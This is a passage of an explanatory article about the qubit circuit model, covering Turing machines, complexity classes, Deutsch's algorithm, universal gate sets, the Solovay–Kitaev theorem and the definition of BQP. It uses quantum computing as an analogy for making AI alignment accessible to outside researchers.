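# The qubit circuit model: how computer scientists could work on quantum computing without physics, and whether AI alignment has an equivalent

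## Computing, quantum physics and the problem of admitting outsiders

The qubit circuit model is a mathematical description of a quantum computer, a machine that computes using the quantum behavior of very small physical systems. In the model, the machine is a row of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and a program is a list of simple operations on them. The model doesn't specify what the qubits are made of. The theory of computation was almost fifty years old when physicists brought quantum mechanics into it, and in the 1990s the circuit model let computer scientists with no training in physics prove theorems about machines nobody had built yet. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, would also like help from other disciplines, but it is unclear whether they have a model that newcomers could pick up in the same way.

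### How theorists describe computation

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing arrived at an exact definition of an algorithm by analyzing how a human clerk calculates. *The Philosophy of Quantum Computing* (Cuffaro, 2021) describes the clerk as having a notebook, a finite alphabet of symbols, a finite number of relevant states of mind and a short list of elementary actions. A Turing machine has matching parts: a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, a finite set of internal states, and a fixed rule. The rule determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. For example, a machine that checks whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s needs two working states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It moves right along the string, switches state at every 1 and stops at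 the first blank square. Turing showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine on its tape.

A Boolean circuit is closer to hardware. Bits travel along wires through gates such as AND, OR and NOT, without loops, until an answer comes out. NAND gates (AND followed by NOT) are enough to build any circuit. Since a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists also require that one efficient procedure can generate the circuit for any given length, because otherwise a designer could build the answers to uncomputable questions into the wiring. Under that condition, circuits of modest size and fast Turing machines solve exactly the same problems.

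"Modest" and "fast" have a precise meaning. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on an input of n bits, it takes at most k·nᶜ steps, where k and c are constants. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. In 1965, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed counting polynomial time as efficient and anything slower as inefficient. This definition is crude, since it counts an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as efficient even though it is useless. But it is convenient because an efficient algorithm that calls an efficient subroutine is still efficient. For example, an algorithm that makes n² calls to a subroutine of n³ steps takes about n⁵ steps, which is still polynomial. For much the same reason, moving from a Turing machine to a circuit or a laptop changes the number of steps but not whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time.

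Allowing a small chance of error can greatly reduce the work a computation takes. *Quantum Computation* (Aharonov, 1998) gives the example of determining whether the N bits in a database are all equal or half 0 and half 1. A method that is always correct may have to read N/2 + 1 bits. A method that reads 100 randomly chosen bits, and answers "all equal" if they agree, is wrong with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹, however large N is.

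Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into complexity classes by the machine and resources sufficient to solve them. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (Watrous, 2008) formally defines the five classes below, and *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (Aaronson, 2004) defines them more loosely in plain words.

| Class | What it takes to be in the class | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
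| P | An ordinary machine always answers correctly in polynomial time. | Is this network connected? |
| BPP | A machine with random coin flips answers in polynomial time and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input. | Do these two algebraic formulas agree once multiplied out? |
| NP | Whenever the answer is yes, there is a short proof that an ordinary machine can check in polynomial time. | Can some choice of true and false for the variables make this logical formula true? |
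| PP | As for BPP, but the probability of being right need only exceed 1/2, by however little. | Do at least half of all such choices make the formula true? |
| PSPACE | An ordinary machine answers correctly using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. | Can the first player force a win in this board game of limited length? |

BPP and PP have similar definitions but differ greatly in practice. With BPP's 2/3 chance of success, a user can repeat the run and take the majority answer, and the error soon becomes negligible. In PP the margin over 1/2 may be as small as one part in 2ⁿ, and then no feasible number of repetitions reveals which answer is more likely. BPP and NP both contain P, PP contains both of them, and PSPACE contains PP. Nobody has proved that any two of these five classes differ.

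### A claim about every possible computer

According to the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, a Turing machine can carry out anything that counts as an algorithm, given enough time. By the early 1970s theorists had noticed something stronger. Whenever someone proposed a new model of computation, a Turing machine seemed able to imitate it at polynomial cost. Nielsen and Chuang, in *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, a widely used textbook, describe how this observation became a thesis of its own and soon needed an amendment. In the mid-1970s Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen found a fast test for prime numbers that relied on random choices, at a time when nobody had a fast test without them. Theorists responded by letting the reference machine flip coins too. (A fast test without coin flips turned up in 2002, and most theorists now expect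 P and BPP to be the same class.)

The amended version is the extended Church–Turing thesis. *Quantum Complexity Theory* (Bernstein and Vazirani, 1997) states it as the claim that any "reasonable" model of computation "can be efficiently simulated on a probabilistic Turing ...", where "reasonable" means physically realizable in principle. If the thesis is true, a theorist can study one abstract machine and ignore hardware, because "efficiently solvable" means the same thing on every computer anyone could build.

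This is a claim about what physics permits, so no mathematical proof could establish it, but it had survived a number of challenges. Aharonov lists several machines that seem to solve very hard problems quickly, but each turns out to need an exponential amount of time or some other resource. A computer made of DNA needs exponentially many molecules. A contraption of rods and balls appears to work instantly, but only if one ignores the delay as motion passes along the rods. Adi Shamir's fast method of factoring integers requires exponential precision. All these proposals relied on classical physics, the physics that preceded quantum mechanics.

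### Feynman's simulation problem and Deutsch's machine

In *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982), the physicist Richard Feynman asked what it would take for a computer to imitate nature exactly. He required that the computer grow only in proportion to the region of space and time it simulates. If each of R particles can sit at any of N points, there are Nᴿ arrangements, and a computer that stores a probability for every one of them breaks this rule. For ordinary chance, the computer can instead flip coins to behave as randomly as nature does, and anyone who wants the probabilities can estimate them by repeating the run and counting the outcomes.

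Quantum mechanics seems to rule out this solution. The theory assigns each arrangement an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is the probability of finding that arrangement. A system of 300 two-state particles has 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Feynman tried to rewrite the theory in terms of quantities that a coin-flipping machine could sample. For one two-state particle, this gives four numbers that should be probabilities, such as 0.6, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 1, and the combinations that correspond to real measurements are all valid probabilities (0.6 − 0.1 gives a 50% chance, for instance), but a machine can't sample the four numbers themselves because it can't take a branch with probability −0.1.

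Feynman added an argument from experiments on pairs of photons, in which two detectors set to the same angle always agree. A classical mechanism in which each photon carries its own instructions can reproduce that agreement, but then detectors set 30 degrees apart can agree at most two-thirds of the time. Quantum theory predicts three-quarters, and the experiments confirm it.

This argument excludes only local classical machines, those whose parts respond only to their immediate surroundings. An ordinary computer that keeps track of all the amplitudes can still reproduce the statistics, though it needs exponential time. Feynman had no proof that a faster method is impossible, and nobody has one now. Bernstein and Vazirani write only that the "natural" simulation slows down exponentially and that it is unclear how to do better. A proof is hard to find because, as de Wolf (2019) explains in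 *Quantum Computing*, proving that quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem outside BPP would also prove that P and PSPACE differ, which has been an open question since the 1960s. The threat to the extended thesis is therefore serious, but it is not a refutation.

Feynman's remedy was to build the computer out of quantum parts. He suggested that a lattice of two-state systems might be able to imitate every other quantum system, much as a universal computer imitates every other computer. He thought the question would be easy to settle and left it to others.

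Three years later another physicist, Deutsch (1985), proposed a definite machine in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. He restated the Church–Turing thesis as the physical principle that one universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Turing's machine cannot do this even in a classical world, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch's quantum Turing machine still has a finite processor and an unlimited tape, but the whole machine can be in a superposition, a combination of many definite configurations with an amplitude for each. One fixed rule advances it step by step, and the programmer chooses only the starting state. Deutsch did not accept Feynman's lattice as a computer because programming it requires choosing its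 laws of motion.

In his 1985 paper, Deutsch sought a machine that could simulate physics perfectly. Later accounts, including Nielsen and Chuang's, describe him as seeking one that could do so *efficiently*, which is a different requirement. Bernstein and Vazirani point out that his universal machine could take exponentially longer than the machine it imitated. Deutsch did find a quantum program that could tell whether a function has the same value at 0 and at 1 by evaluating it once instead of twice, but it succeeded only half the time, so on average it saved nothing. Bernstein and Vazirani, both computer scientists, constructed a universal quantum machine with polynomial overhead and gave the first formal evidence against the extended thesis. By the time their full paper appeared, Peter Shor's fast quantum algorithm for factoring integers (1994) had drawn wide attention to the field, and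 the circuit model that Deutsch introduced in 1989 was available as an alternative to the quantum Turing machine.

### Computing without erasing

The rule that advances a quantum computer must be reversible, so the state after a step always determines the state before it. Ordinary logic is not reversible. For example, when an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs may have been 00, 01 or 10. Early work on quantum computing therefore addressed the worry that a quantum computer might be weaker than an ordinary one. Charles Bennett had already resolved this worry in 1973 by constructing a reversible Turing machine that computes everything an ordinary Turing machine can.

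A logic gate can be made reversible by keeping its inputs. A Toffoli gate takes three bits a, b and c, leaves a and b alone, and flips c exactly when a and b are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. If c starts as 1, the third output is the NAND of a and b. If b starts as 1 and c as 0, the third output is a copy of a. NAND and copying are enough to build any Boolean circuit, so Toffoli gates are too.

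Each reversible gate leaves its inputs behind, so scratch bits accumulate. Bennett's solution was to copy out the answer and then run the computation backwards, which clears the scratch bits and roughly doubles the running time. Aaronson explains that quantum algorithms depend on this cleaning because leftover bits would prevent interference, in which the amplitudes of a superposition's branches cancel or reinforce one another. In an algorithm that calls itself, the doubling recurs at every level, so a recursion d levels deep is slower by a factor of 2ᵈ. Apart from such cases the overhead is mild, so a quantum computer can efficiently do whatever an ordinary computer with coin flips can.

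### What a programmer can ignore

All this was available by the late 1980s, but it was written in terms from physics. Feynman's lecture uses spin lattices and Bose particles, and Deutsch's paper uses observables and density matrices. Someone who knew only about algorithms had to learn a lot of physics before asking what such a machine could compute.

In their own field, computer scientists were used to avoiding that sort of preparation by using abstractions, which are simplified models with stated rules that people can reason about without knowing how the real thing works underneath. The bit is an everyday example. Matuschak and Nielsen note in *Quantum computing for the very curious*, an online introduction, that memory chips mostly store bits as electric charges on tiny capacitors, that old-fashioned hard disks use small magnets, and that many programmers never think about either. A programmer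 who knows nothing about transistors can write a sorting routine and prove that it works, because the proof uses only the rules for bits. This depends on hardware designers, who work hard to hide the physical differences. But people who write high-performance programs still think about which kind of memory holds their data, because it affects the program's speed.

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their behavior line by line. They adjust a very large set of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, but what scores well may differ from what they wanted, and they cannot reliably tell from the numbers what the network has learned to do. Parts of this problem resemble ones that other disciplines have studied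 for decades. Complexity theorists know ways for a weak checker to test the claims of a powerful, untrusted prover, and economists study how to employ an agent whose effort nobody can observe, so alignment researchers want people from such fields to join in. But an outsider, meaning a researcher trained in another field who takes up a problem without first learning the field it came from, needs a statement of the problem that is complete without that background. Much of alignment still depends on the details of how particular systems work and on terms with no agreed definition.

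Quantum computing had a similar problem and overcame it in about a decade. What made the qubit circuit model usable by people who knew no physics? Does alignment have a comparable model, or could someone build one?

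## Qubits, gates and circuits defined without physics

The circuit model consists of a few rules of linear algebra, most of which resemble rules that computer scientists already use for random bits. In *A Physics-Free Introduction to the Quantum Computation Model*, Fenner uses this resemblance to explain the model to computer scientists who have never studied physics and may not want to. The paper starts from Boolean circuits, adds gates that flip coins, and then changes two rules to arrive at quantum circuits.

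### From probabilities to amplitudes

Suppose a program holds n bits whose values depend on coin flips. A list of 2ⁿ probabilities, one for each string of n bits, describes their state. For a single bit, the list (1, 0) means the bit is certainly 0, and (½, ½) means it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A gate that acts at random is a matrix that multiplies the list. One of Fenner's examples turns a 0 into a 1 with probability 3/8 and a 1 into a 0 with probability 1/4, so the columns of its matrix are (5/8, 3/8) and (1/4, 3/4). No entry is negative and each column adds up to 1, so the new list is also a list of probabilities. Mathematicians call such a matrix stochastic.

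Fenner gets the quantum model by allowing negative entries and requiring gates to preserve the sum of the entries' squares instead of the sum of the entries. The entries are now amplitudes, and their squares are probabilities.

| | n random bits | n qubits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | 2ⁿ probabilities that add up to 1 | 2ⁿ amplitudes whose squared sizes add up to 1 |
| Gate | A stochastic matrix: no negative entries, and each column adds up to 1 | A unitary matrix: each column has length 1, and different columns are perpendicular |
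| Reading the result | Each string appears with its probability | Each string appears with the squared size of its amplitude as its probability |

Most definitions allow complex amplitudes, which are convenient but add no computing power. Fenner replaces every number x + yi with a 2×2 block of real numbers, which turns a circuit with complex amplitudes into one with real amplitudes and one extra qubit.

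In the usual notation, |01⟩ stands for the list with a 1 in the position for the string 01 and a 0 everywhere else. A single qubit is in a state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where |a|² + |b|² = 1. Because gates are linear, a single-qubit gate is defined by what it does to |0⟩ and |1⟩. NOT swaps them. The Z gate leaves |0⟩ unchanged and turns |1⟩ into −|1⟩. The Hadamard gate, H, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The controlled-NOT gate, or CNOT, acts on two qubits and flips the second (the target) when the first (the control) is 1, so it swaps |10⟩ and |11⟩ and leaves |00⟩ and |01⟩ unchanged. An ordinary logic gate is also a quantum gate if it is reversible, because its matrix only rearranges the list. The Toffoli gate therefore qualifies, but AND doesn't because it isn't reversible.

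To describe two separate qubits as a pair, one multiplies their amplitudes, just as one multiplies the probabilities of independent coins. The name for this operation is the tensor product. For example, 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ and 0.8|0⟩ − 0.6|1⟩ together give

0.48|00⟩ − 0.36|01⟩ + 0.64|10⟩ − 0.48|11⟩.

Not every state of two qubits is a product of this kind. The physicist Mermin (2002), in *From Cbits to Qbits*, tests for a product state by checking that the amplitude of 00 times that of 11 equals the amplitude of 01 times that of 10. In the example, both products are −0.2304. But applying H to the first qubit of |00⟩, and then a CNOT with that qubit as the control, gives (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, where one product is ½ and the other is 0. Two qubits in such a state are entangled, and neither has a state of its own. The probabilities of two coins that always agree fail the same test, so the algebra is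 familiar from correlated random bits. However, Feynman's photon argument shows that instructions carried by each particle can't explain everything entangled particles do.

Measuring a row of qubits yields one string and leaves the row in the state for that string, so a second measurement repeats the answer and nobody can read the amplitudes off the qubits. A program can also measure only some of the qubits. In the pair above, the first qubit gives 0 with probability 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. If the result is 0, one finds the new state by deleting the strings that disagree with it and rescaling the rest to length 1, which leaves the second qubit in 0.8|0⟩ − 0.6|1⟩. Conditioning a list of probabilities on an observation works the same way.

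A quantum circuit is a finite list of gates applied to a row of qubits, which start in a definite string and are measured at the end. In diagrams such as those in *Circuits*, part of an IBM online course, each qubit is a horizontal line and the gates are placed on the lines from left to right, with no loops. As with Boolean circuits, one ordinary program must be able to generate the circuit for each input length. The numbers in the gates must also be easy to compute; otherwise a designer could hide the answers to a hard problem in their digits.

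### Why two Hadamard gates undo each other

A fair coin flip turns (1, 0) into (½, ½), and another flip leaves it at (½, ½). The Hadamard gate looks like a quantum version of the coin flip, since a measurement right after it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. But two Hadamard gates in a row give

|0⟩ → (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → ½(|0⟩ + |1⟩) + ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩) = |0⟩,

and a measurement now gives 0 with certainty.

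A bit can get from 0 to 1 in two steps by staying at 0 and then changing, or by changing first and then staying at 1. With coins, each route has probability ¼, so the total is ½. With Hadamard gates, the first route has amplitude ½ and the second has amplitude −½, so they cancel. The two routes that end at 0 both have amplitude ½ and add up to 1. This is called interference, and it can't happen with coins because probabilities are never negative.

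Mermin warns against thinking of (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 as a bit that is already 0 or 1, with its value hidden until someone looks. If it were, the second Hadamard gate would produce a random result for either value, as it does when someone measures the qubit between the two gates.

An amplitude's sign can also affect later measurements, even when it doesn't affect the current probabilities. Suppose a Z gate comes between the two Hadamard gates. It changes (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, which has the same probabilities, but the second Hadamard gate turns this state into |1⟩, so the final answer is certain to be 1 instead of 0. Only differences in sign between amplitudes matter, because no measurement can detect a change in the sign of every amplitude at once.

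### Deutsch's problem with one query

Deutsch's problem from 1985 shows how an algorithm can use interference. Let f be a function that takes one bit and returns one bit. There are four such functions: always 0, always 1, "same as the input" and "opposite of the input". The task is to determine whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. The algorithm can use f only as an oracle, or black box, that it can query but not look inside, and its efficiency is measured by the number of queries it makes. An ordinary algorithm needs two queries, because f(1) can be either 0 or 1 whatever the value of f(0).

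A quantum circuit needs the oracle in reversible form. The oracle gate acts on two qubits. It keeps the input x in the first and flips the second if f(x) = 1. The version below, from *Quantum Algorithms Revisited* (Cleve, Ekert, Macchiavello and Mosca, 1997), always succeeds, unlike Deutsch's original program. The qubits start in |01⟩, a Hadamard gate acts on each, the oracle gate acts once, and another Hadamard gate acts on the first qubit. Each cell of the table lists the amplitudes of 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order, with 0.71 standing for 1/√2.

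| After | Always 0 | Always 1 | Same as input | Opposite of input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| H on both qubits | ½, −½, ½, −½ | ½, −½, ½, −½ | ½, −½, ½, −½ | ½, −½, ½, −½ |
| The query | ½, −½, ½, −½ | −½, ½, −½, ½ | ½, −½, −½, ½ | −½, ½, ½, −½ |
| H on the first qubit | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | −0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 0, −0.71, 0.71 |

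In the last row, the strings that begin with 1 have amplitude 0 when f is constant, and the strings that begin with 0 have amplitude 0 when it is not. Measuring the first qubit therefore always gives 0 if f(0) = f(1) and always gives 1 otherwise.

Before the query, the second qubit is in the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so flipping the qubit only multiplies its state by −1. The query therefore multiplies the |0⟩ part of the first qubit by −1 if f(0) = 1, and the |1⟩ part by −1 if f(1) = 1. The last Hadamard gate makes the answer depend on whether the two signs differ, as it did with the Z gate.

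One query is enough because the problem requires only a comparison of f(0) and f(1). The circuit does not give the two values separately. The final amplitudes for "always 0" and "always 1" differ only by an overall sign, so no measurement can distinguish those two functions. According to *Quantum algorithms for optimizers* (2024), this was the first quantum speedup. The speedup is in the number of queries, which is a different measure from the number of gates. *Quantum Algorithms Revisited* describes the other quantum algorithms then known in the same terms, as interference between branches whose amplitudes the computation has altered.

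### Circuits instead of quantum Turing machines

Deutsch's 1985 paper described its computer as a quantum Turing machine, which is much harder to program than a circuit. For each internal state and symbol, the machine's rule assigns an amplitude to every combination of new state, new symbol and head movement. Most such rules are not allowed, because the whole machine must evolve unitarily. After a few steps the head may be in a superposition of positions on the tape. It isn't obvious how to tell when the machine has finished, since looking at it is a measurement. Deutsch proposed checking at intervals, while Bernstein and Vazirani fixed the number of steps in advance. Bernstein and Vazirani also found that looping, branching and running one program after another are "not straightforward" on these machines. If one branch of a superposition finishes a subroutine before another, for example,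 the two may no longer interfere.

In 1989 Deutsch introduced an alternative, networks of quantum gates joined by wires. The networks could contain loops and time delays, as a real computer's electronics do. Deutsch was mostly interested in what the networks could compute and paid little attention to how many gates they needed. In *Quantum Circuit Complexity* (1993), Yao removed the loops and counted the gates, which gave theorists a quantum counterpart of the Boolean circuits they already knew.

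Yao also proved that if a quantum Turing machine runs for t steps, a circuit whose size is polynomial in t can produce the same distribution of results. *Revisiting the simulation of quantum Turing machines by quantum circuits* (Molina and Watrous, 2018) puts the size at about t². The other direction is easier to prove, and it shows that a quantum Turing machine can run any efficiently generated family of circuits with polynomial overhead.

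Simulating an ordinary Turing machine with a circuit is a standard exercise. In t steps the head can reach at most 2t + 1 squares of the tape. A square's contents after each step depend only on that square and its two neighbors, so copies of one small circuit, one for every square and every step, can simulate the machine. The quantum version can't use this circuit, because computing one square from three is not reversible. If a designer replaces the circuit with a unitary gate on all three squares, neighboring gates overlap and the result depends on their order.

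Yao solved this by applying one gate G to each group of three neighboring squares in turn, moving along the tape. Every square carries a mark that records whether the head is there and, if so, whether it has already moved during the current step. G carries out the machine's rule when the head is on the middle square and has not yet moved, and does nothing on all other configurations that can occur. A unitary matrix with these properties exists because the configurations that G creates are always perpendicular to the ones it must leave alone. Each sweep along the tape simulates one step of the machine. Yao used this theorem to answer a question that Bernstein and Vazirani had left open, showing that an efficient universal machine can also simulate machines whose head sometimes stays where it is.

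Molina and Watrous report that circuits had in effect replaced quantum Turing machines in research on algorithms and complexity by the mid- to late 1990s, and they credit Yao's proof with making the change possible. The proof alone doesn't explain why people preferred circuits. In *Elementary gates for quantum computation* (1995), Barenco, Bennett and colleagues note a practical difference, which is that a circuit's control is classical and only its data are quantum. In a quantum Turing machine, the head position and internal state that control the computation can also be in superposition. For a circuit, an ordinary program can list every gate and the qubits it acts on before the first gate is applied. All looping and branching can take place in that program, where programmers already know how to handle them.

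### Which gates are enough

The model allows any unitary matrix as a gate, but a machine can offer only a limited selection, and it would be inconvenient if every theorem depended on that selection. Deutsch's 1989 paper described a single three-qubit gate, an extension of the Toffoli gate, that can be used to approximate any circuit. Barenco (1995), in *A Universal Two–Bit Gate for Quantum Computation*, then constructed Deutsch's gate from copies of a single two-qubit gate. Barenco, Bennett and colleagues proved what became the standard result, that one-qubit gates and CNOT are enough to build every unitary matrix on any number of qubits exactly.

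The proof first factors an arbitrary unitary matrix into simpler ones that each mix only two amplitudes, by a procedure much like the elimination method for solving linear equations. Suppose one of these simpler matrices mixes the amplitudes of 000 and 111. Gates that flip one bit when the other bits have given values can move the amplitude of 000 to 001 and then to 011. The strings 011 and 111 differ only in the first bit, so their amplitudes can be mixed by applying a one-qubit gate to the first qubit only when the other two, the control qubits, are both 1. The same flips in reverse order then move the amplitudes back. The last step is to build gates with several control qubits out of gates with one, and gates with one control qubit out of CNOT and one-qubit gates.

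This last stage depends on a cancellation. A rotation by θ is the matrix with columns (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). Suppose the target qubit should rotate by 60 degrees if the control is 1. The circuit applies CNOT, rotates the target by −30 degrees, applies CNOT again and then rotates the target by +30 degrees. If the control is 0, the CNOTs do nothing and the rotations cancel. If the control is 1, the CNOTs apply NOT to the target before and after the −30 degree rotation, which reverses its direction, so the total is 60 degrees.

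Barenco and colleagues show that the same trick works for every one-qubit gate W with determinant 1. There are gates A, B and C for which ABC is the identity and AXBXC equals W, where X is NOT. If the determinant is not 1, one more gate on the control qubit supplies the missing factor. Any controlled one-qubit gate therefore needs at most six basic gates: four one-qubit gates and two CNOTs.

The whole construction takes on the order of n³4ⁿ gates for an arbitrary matrix on n qubits. No method can avoid exponential growth in general, because such a matrix has 4ⁿ free parameters and each gate sets only a few. A quantum algorithm is efficient only if its matrix is one of the few that a short list of gates can produce.

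The construction still assumes an infinite supply of one-qubit gates, one for every possible angle. A finite set can only approximate most of them. If each of m gates is within ε/m of the intended one, the whole circuit is within ε of the intended matrix, and Barenco and colleagues note that the probability of any result then changes by at most 2ε. But each approximation may take many gates from the finite set. Dawson and Nielsen (2005), in *The Solovay-Kitaev algorithm*, consider what would happen if that number grew in inverse proportion to the error allowed for each gate. A circuit of m gates would become one of about m²/ε gates. This could wipe out the advantage of Grover's search algorithm, which needs roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary search needs.

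The Solovay–Kitaev theorem rules this out. It applies to any finite set of one-qubit gates with determinant 1 that contains the inverse of each of its members and whose products come arbitrarily close to every one-qubit gate with determinant 1. For each such set there is a constant c such that, for every target gate and every ε, a sequence of at most about log^c(1/ε) gates from the set comes within ε of the target. An ordinary computer can find the sequence quickly. Versions of the theorem also hold for gates on several qubits.

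Dawson and Nielsen prove the theorem with a nine-line algorithm. The algorithm takes a rough approximation from a stored table and works out the remaining correction. This correction is a gate close to the identity, and it can be written as VWV⁻¹W⁻¹, where V and W are also fairly close to the identity. The algorithm then calls itself to approximate V and W. The errors in V and W largely cancel because each gate appears together with its inverse, so each round reduces an error of ε to about ε^(3/2), up to a constant factor. Each round therefore multiplies the number of correct digits by about 1.5 while making the sequence five times longer, which gives c = log 5/log 1.5 ≈ 3.97. Going from an accuracy of one in a million to one in a trillion makes the sequence about 16 times longer, whereas growth in proportion to 1/ε would make it a million times longer.

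Researchers have since shortened these sequences. The best general exponent was about 3 for two decades, until *Breaking the cubic barrier in the Solovay-Kitaev algorithm* (Kuperberg, 2023) lowered it to about 1.44. (A homework problem in Nielsen and Chuang's textbook claims an exponent of 2, but Kuperberg could not repair the argument.) No method can get below 1, and some gate sets important for error correction already reach 1. The gate set also turned out not to need inverses. *Breaking the cubic barrier for the inverse-free Solovay-Kitaev algorithm* (Bouland, Shyaka and Zhang, 2026) reaches an exponent of 2.988 for one qubit without them, using an algorithm developed with the help of two OpenAI models.

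Such improvements matter to people who compile programs for real machines. Any constant exponent is enough for complexity theory, because a power of a logarithm grows more slowly than any polynomial. A theorist can therefore say that a problem takes polynomially many gates without specifying which gates, just as one can analyze an ordinary algorithm without naming a processor. However, the theorem assumes that each gate in the finite set implements its matrix exactly, which real gates don't.

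### Moving measurements to the end

The model permits measurement only at the end, but programmers often want to measure a qubit partway through and use the result to decide what happens next. Such a program can be rewritten to measure at the end instead. Suppose the qubits are in the state a|0⟩|u⟩ + b|1⟩|v⟩, where u and v are states of the other qubits, and the program is to measure the first qubit and apply a gate G to the others if the result is 1. With probability |a|² the result is 0 and the others are in u. With probability |b|² it is 1 and they end up in Gv. The program can instead apply G with the first qubit as its control, which gives a|0⟩|u⟩ + b|1⟩G|v⟩, and measure the first qubit at the end. The results and their probabilities are the same. Mermin states the general principle that once a computer has stopped acting on a group of qubits, it makes no difference when somebody measures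 them.

If the program goes on using the measured qubit, it needs a record of the result. A CNOT provides one by copying the qubit's value, 0 or 1, onto a fresh qubit that nothing touches again until the end. Consider two Hadamard gates with a measurement between them, which give a random bit instead of a certain 0. With a CNOT in place of the measurement, the state after the first Hadamard gate and the CNOT is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and the second Hadamard gate turns it into

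½(|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩).

The first qubit is 0 with probability ¼ + ¼ = ½, as it should be. The amplitudes that canceled before, ½ and −½, now belong to different strings, 10 and 11, so they no longer cancel. Leftover scratch bits spoil interference in the same way. Postponing each measurement this way takes one extra qubit and one extra gate.

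## BQP: quantum computing as one more complexity class

BQP, short for bounded-error quantum polynomial time, is the class of problems that quantum circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates. Boolean circuits define a class in the same way. BQP's definition differs from BPP's only in the kind of circuit, so complexity theorists could compare it with the classes they already knew and reuse many of their methods.

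### The definition

A yes-or-no problem is in BQP if an ordinary program can print, in time polynomial in n, a quantum circuit that solves the problem for every n-bit input with error probability at most 1/3. This means that measuring the circuit's output qubit gives 1 with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is yes, and at most 1/3 if the answer is no. The circuit can have only polynomially many gates because the program must print it in polynomial time.

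Watrous also allows a problem to come with a promise about its inputs. One example is the promise that a database's bits are either all equal or half 0 and half 1. A database with exactly three 1s breaks this promise, so the circuit may give any answer.

Factoring fits the definition when phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" Asking this for different values of k finds the smallest prime factor by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors, which takes about 1,024 questions for a composite number of 2,048 bits. Shor's algorithm puts the question in BQP, but nobody knows whether it is also in BPP.

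The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary. Suppose each run is right with probability 1/2 + δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, the majority answer of r runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rδ²). For 2/3 and 1/3, δ is 1/6, so the majority answer of 250 runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−13.9), less than one in a million. Thresholds of 0.51 and 0.49 would define the same class, but the same accuracy would take about 69,000 runs. The gap between the thresholds can shrink as the input grows, provided it shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial.

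### Computation as a power of a matrix

*One Complexity Theorist's View of Quantum Computing*, which Fortnow based on a 1999 talk, argues that computer scientists can study BQP without learning physics. Its formulation of BQP shows the resemblance to BPP most clearly. It begins with an ordinary Turing machine running on a fixed input. A configuration of the machine consists of its tape contents, head position and internal state. Let T be a matrix with a row and a column for each configuration, where T(a, b) is 1 if the machine goes from a to b in one step and 0 otherwise. Then the entry Tᵗ(a, b) of the t-th power is 1 exactly when the machine gets from a to b in t steps. The matrix has exponentially many rows, but any single entry of T is easy to compute from the machine's rule.

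Other kinds of machine come from changing which entries T may have.

| Machine | Entries of T | Condition on T | The machine accepts if Tᵗ(start, accept) is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic (P) | 0 or 1 | Exactly one 1 in each row | 1 |
| Nondeterministic (NP) | 0 or 1 | None | Greater than 0 |
| Probabilistic (BPP) | Between 0 and 1 | Multiplying a vector by T preserves the sum of its entries' sizes (the L₁ norm) | At least 2/3 for yes, at most 1/3 for no |
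| Quantum (BQP) | Between −1 and 1 | Multiplying a vector by T preserves the sum of its entries' squares (the square of the L₂ norm) | A number whose square is at least 2/3 for yes, at most 1/3 for no |

The table is for machines with a single accepting configuration. An ordinary machine can meet this condition by erasing its tape before it stops. A quantum machine can't erase, so it copies the answer to a spare qubit and runs the computation backwards, which leaves it in its starting configuration with one extra bit turned on.

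A machine with two configurations shows the effect of changing the norm. Suppose a probabilistic machine stays in its current configuration with probability 9/25 and switches with probability 16/25. After two steps, the probability that it has switched exactly once and is in the other configuration is 2 × (9/25) × (16/25), or about 0.46. A quantum machine has the same single-step probabilities if the rows of T are (3/5, 4/5) and (−4/5, 3/5). If it starts in the first configuration, its amplitude for being in the second after two steps is (3/5)(4/5) + (4/5)(3/5) = 24/25, which gives a probability of about 0.92. Its amplitude for being back in the first is (3/5)(3/5) − (4/5)(4/5) = −7/25, which gives a probability of about 0.08.

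Quantum and probabilistic machines follow the same paths, and a probabilistic machine with many configurations also has exponentially many of them. Fortnow therefore rejects the popular idea that quantum computers are powerful because they explore many possibilities in parallel. Quantum computers also allow negative matrix entries, which let paths cancel.

### Adding up the paths one at a time

Multiplying out the power of the matrix gives

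Tᵗ(start, accept) = Σ T(start, c₁) T(c₁, c₂) ⋯ T(cₜ₋₁, accept),

where the sum runs over every sequence of configurations c₁, …, cₜ₋₁. Each sequence is one path, and the product is its amplitude.

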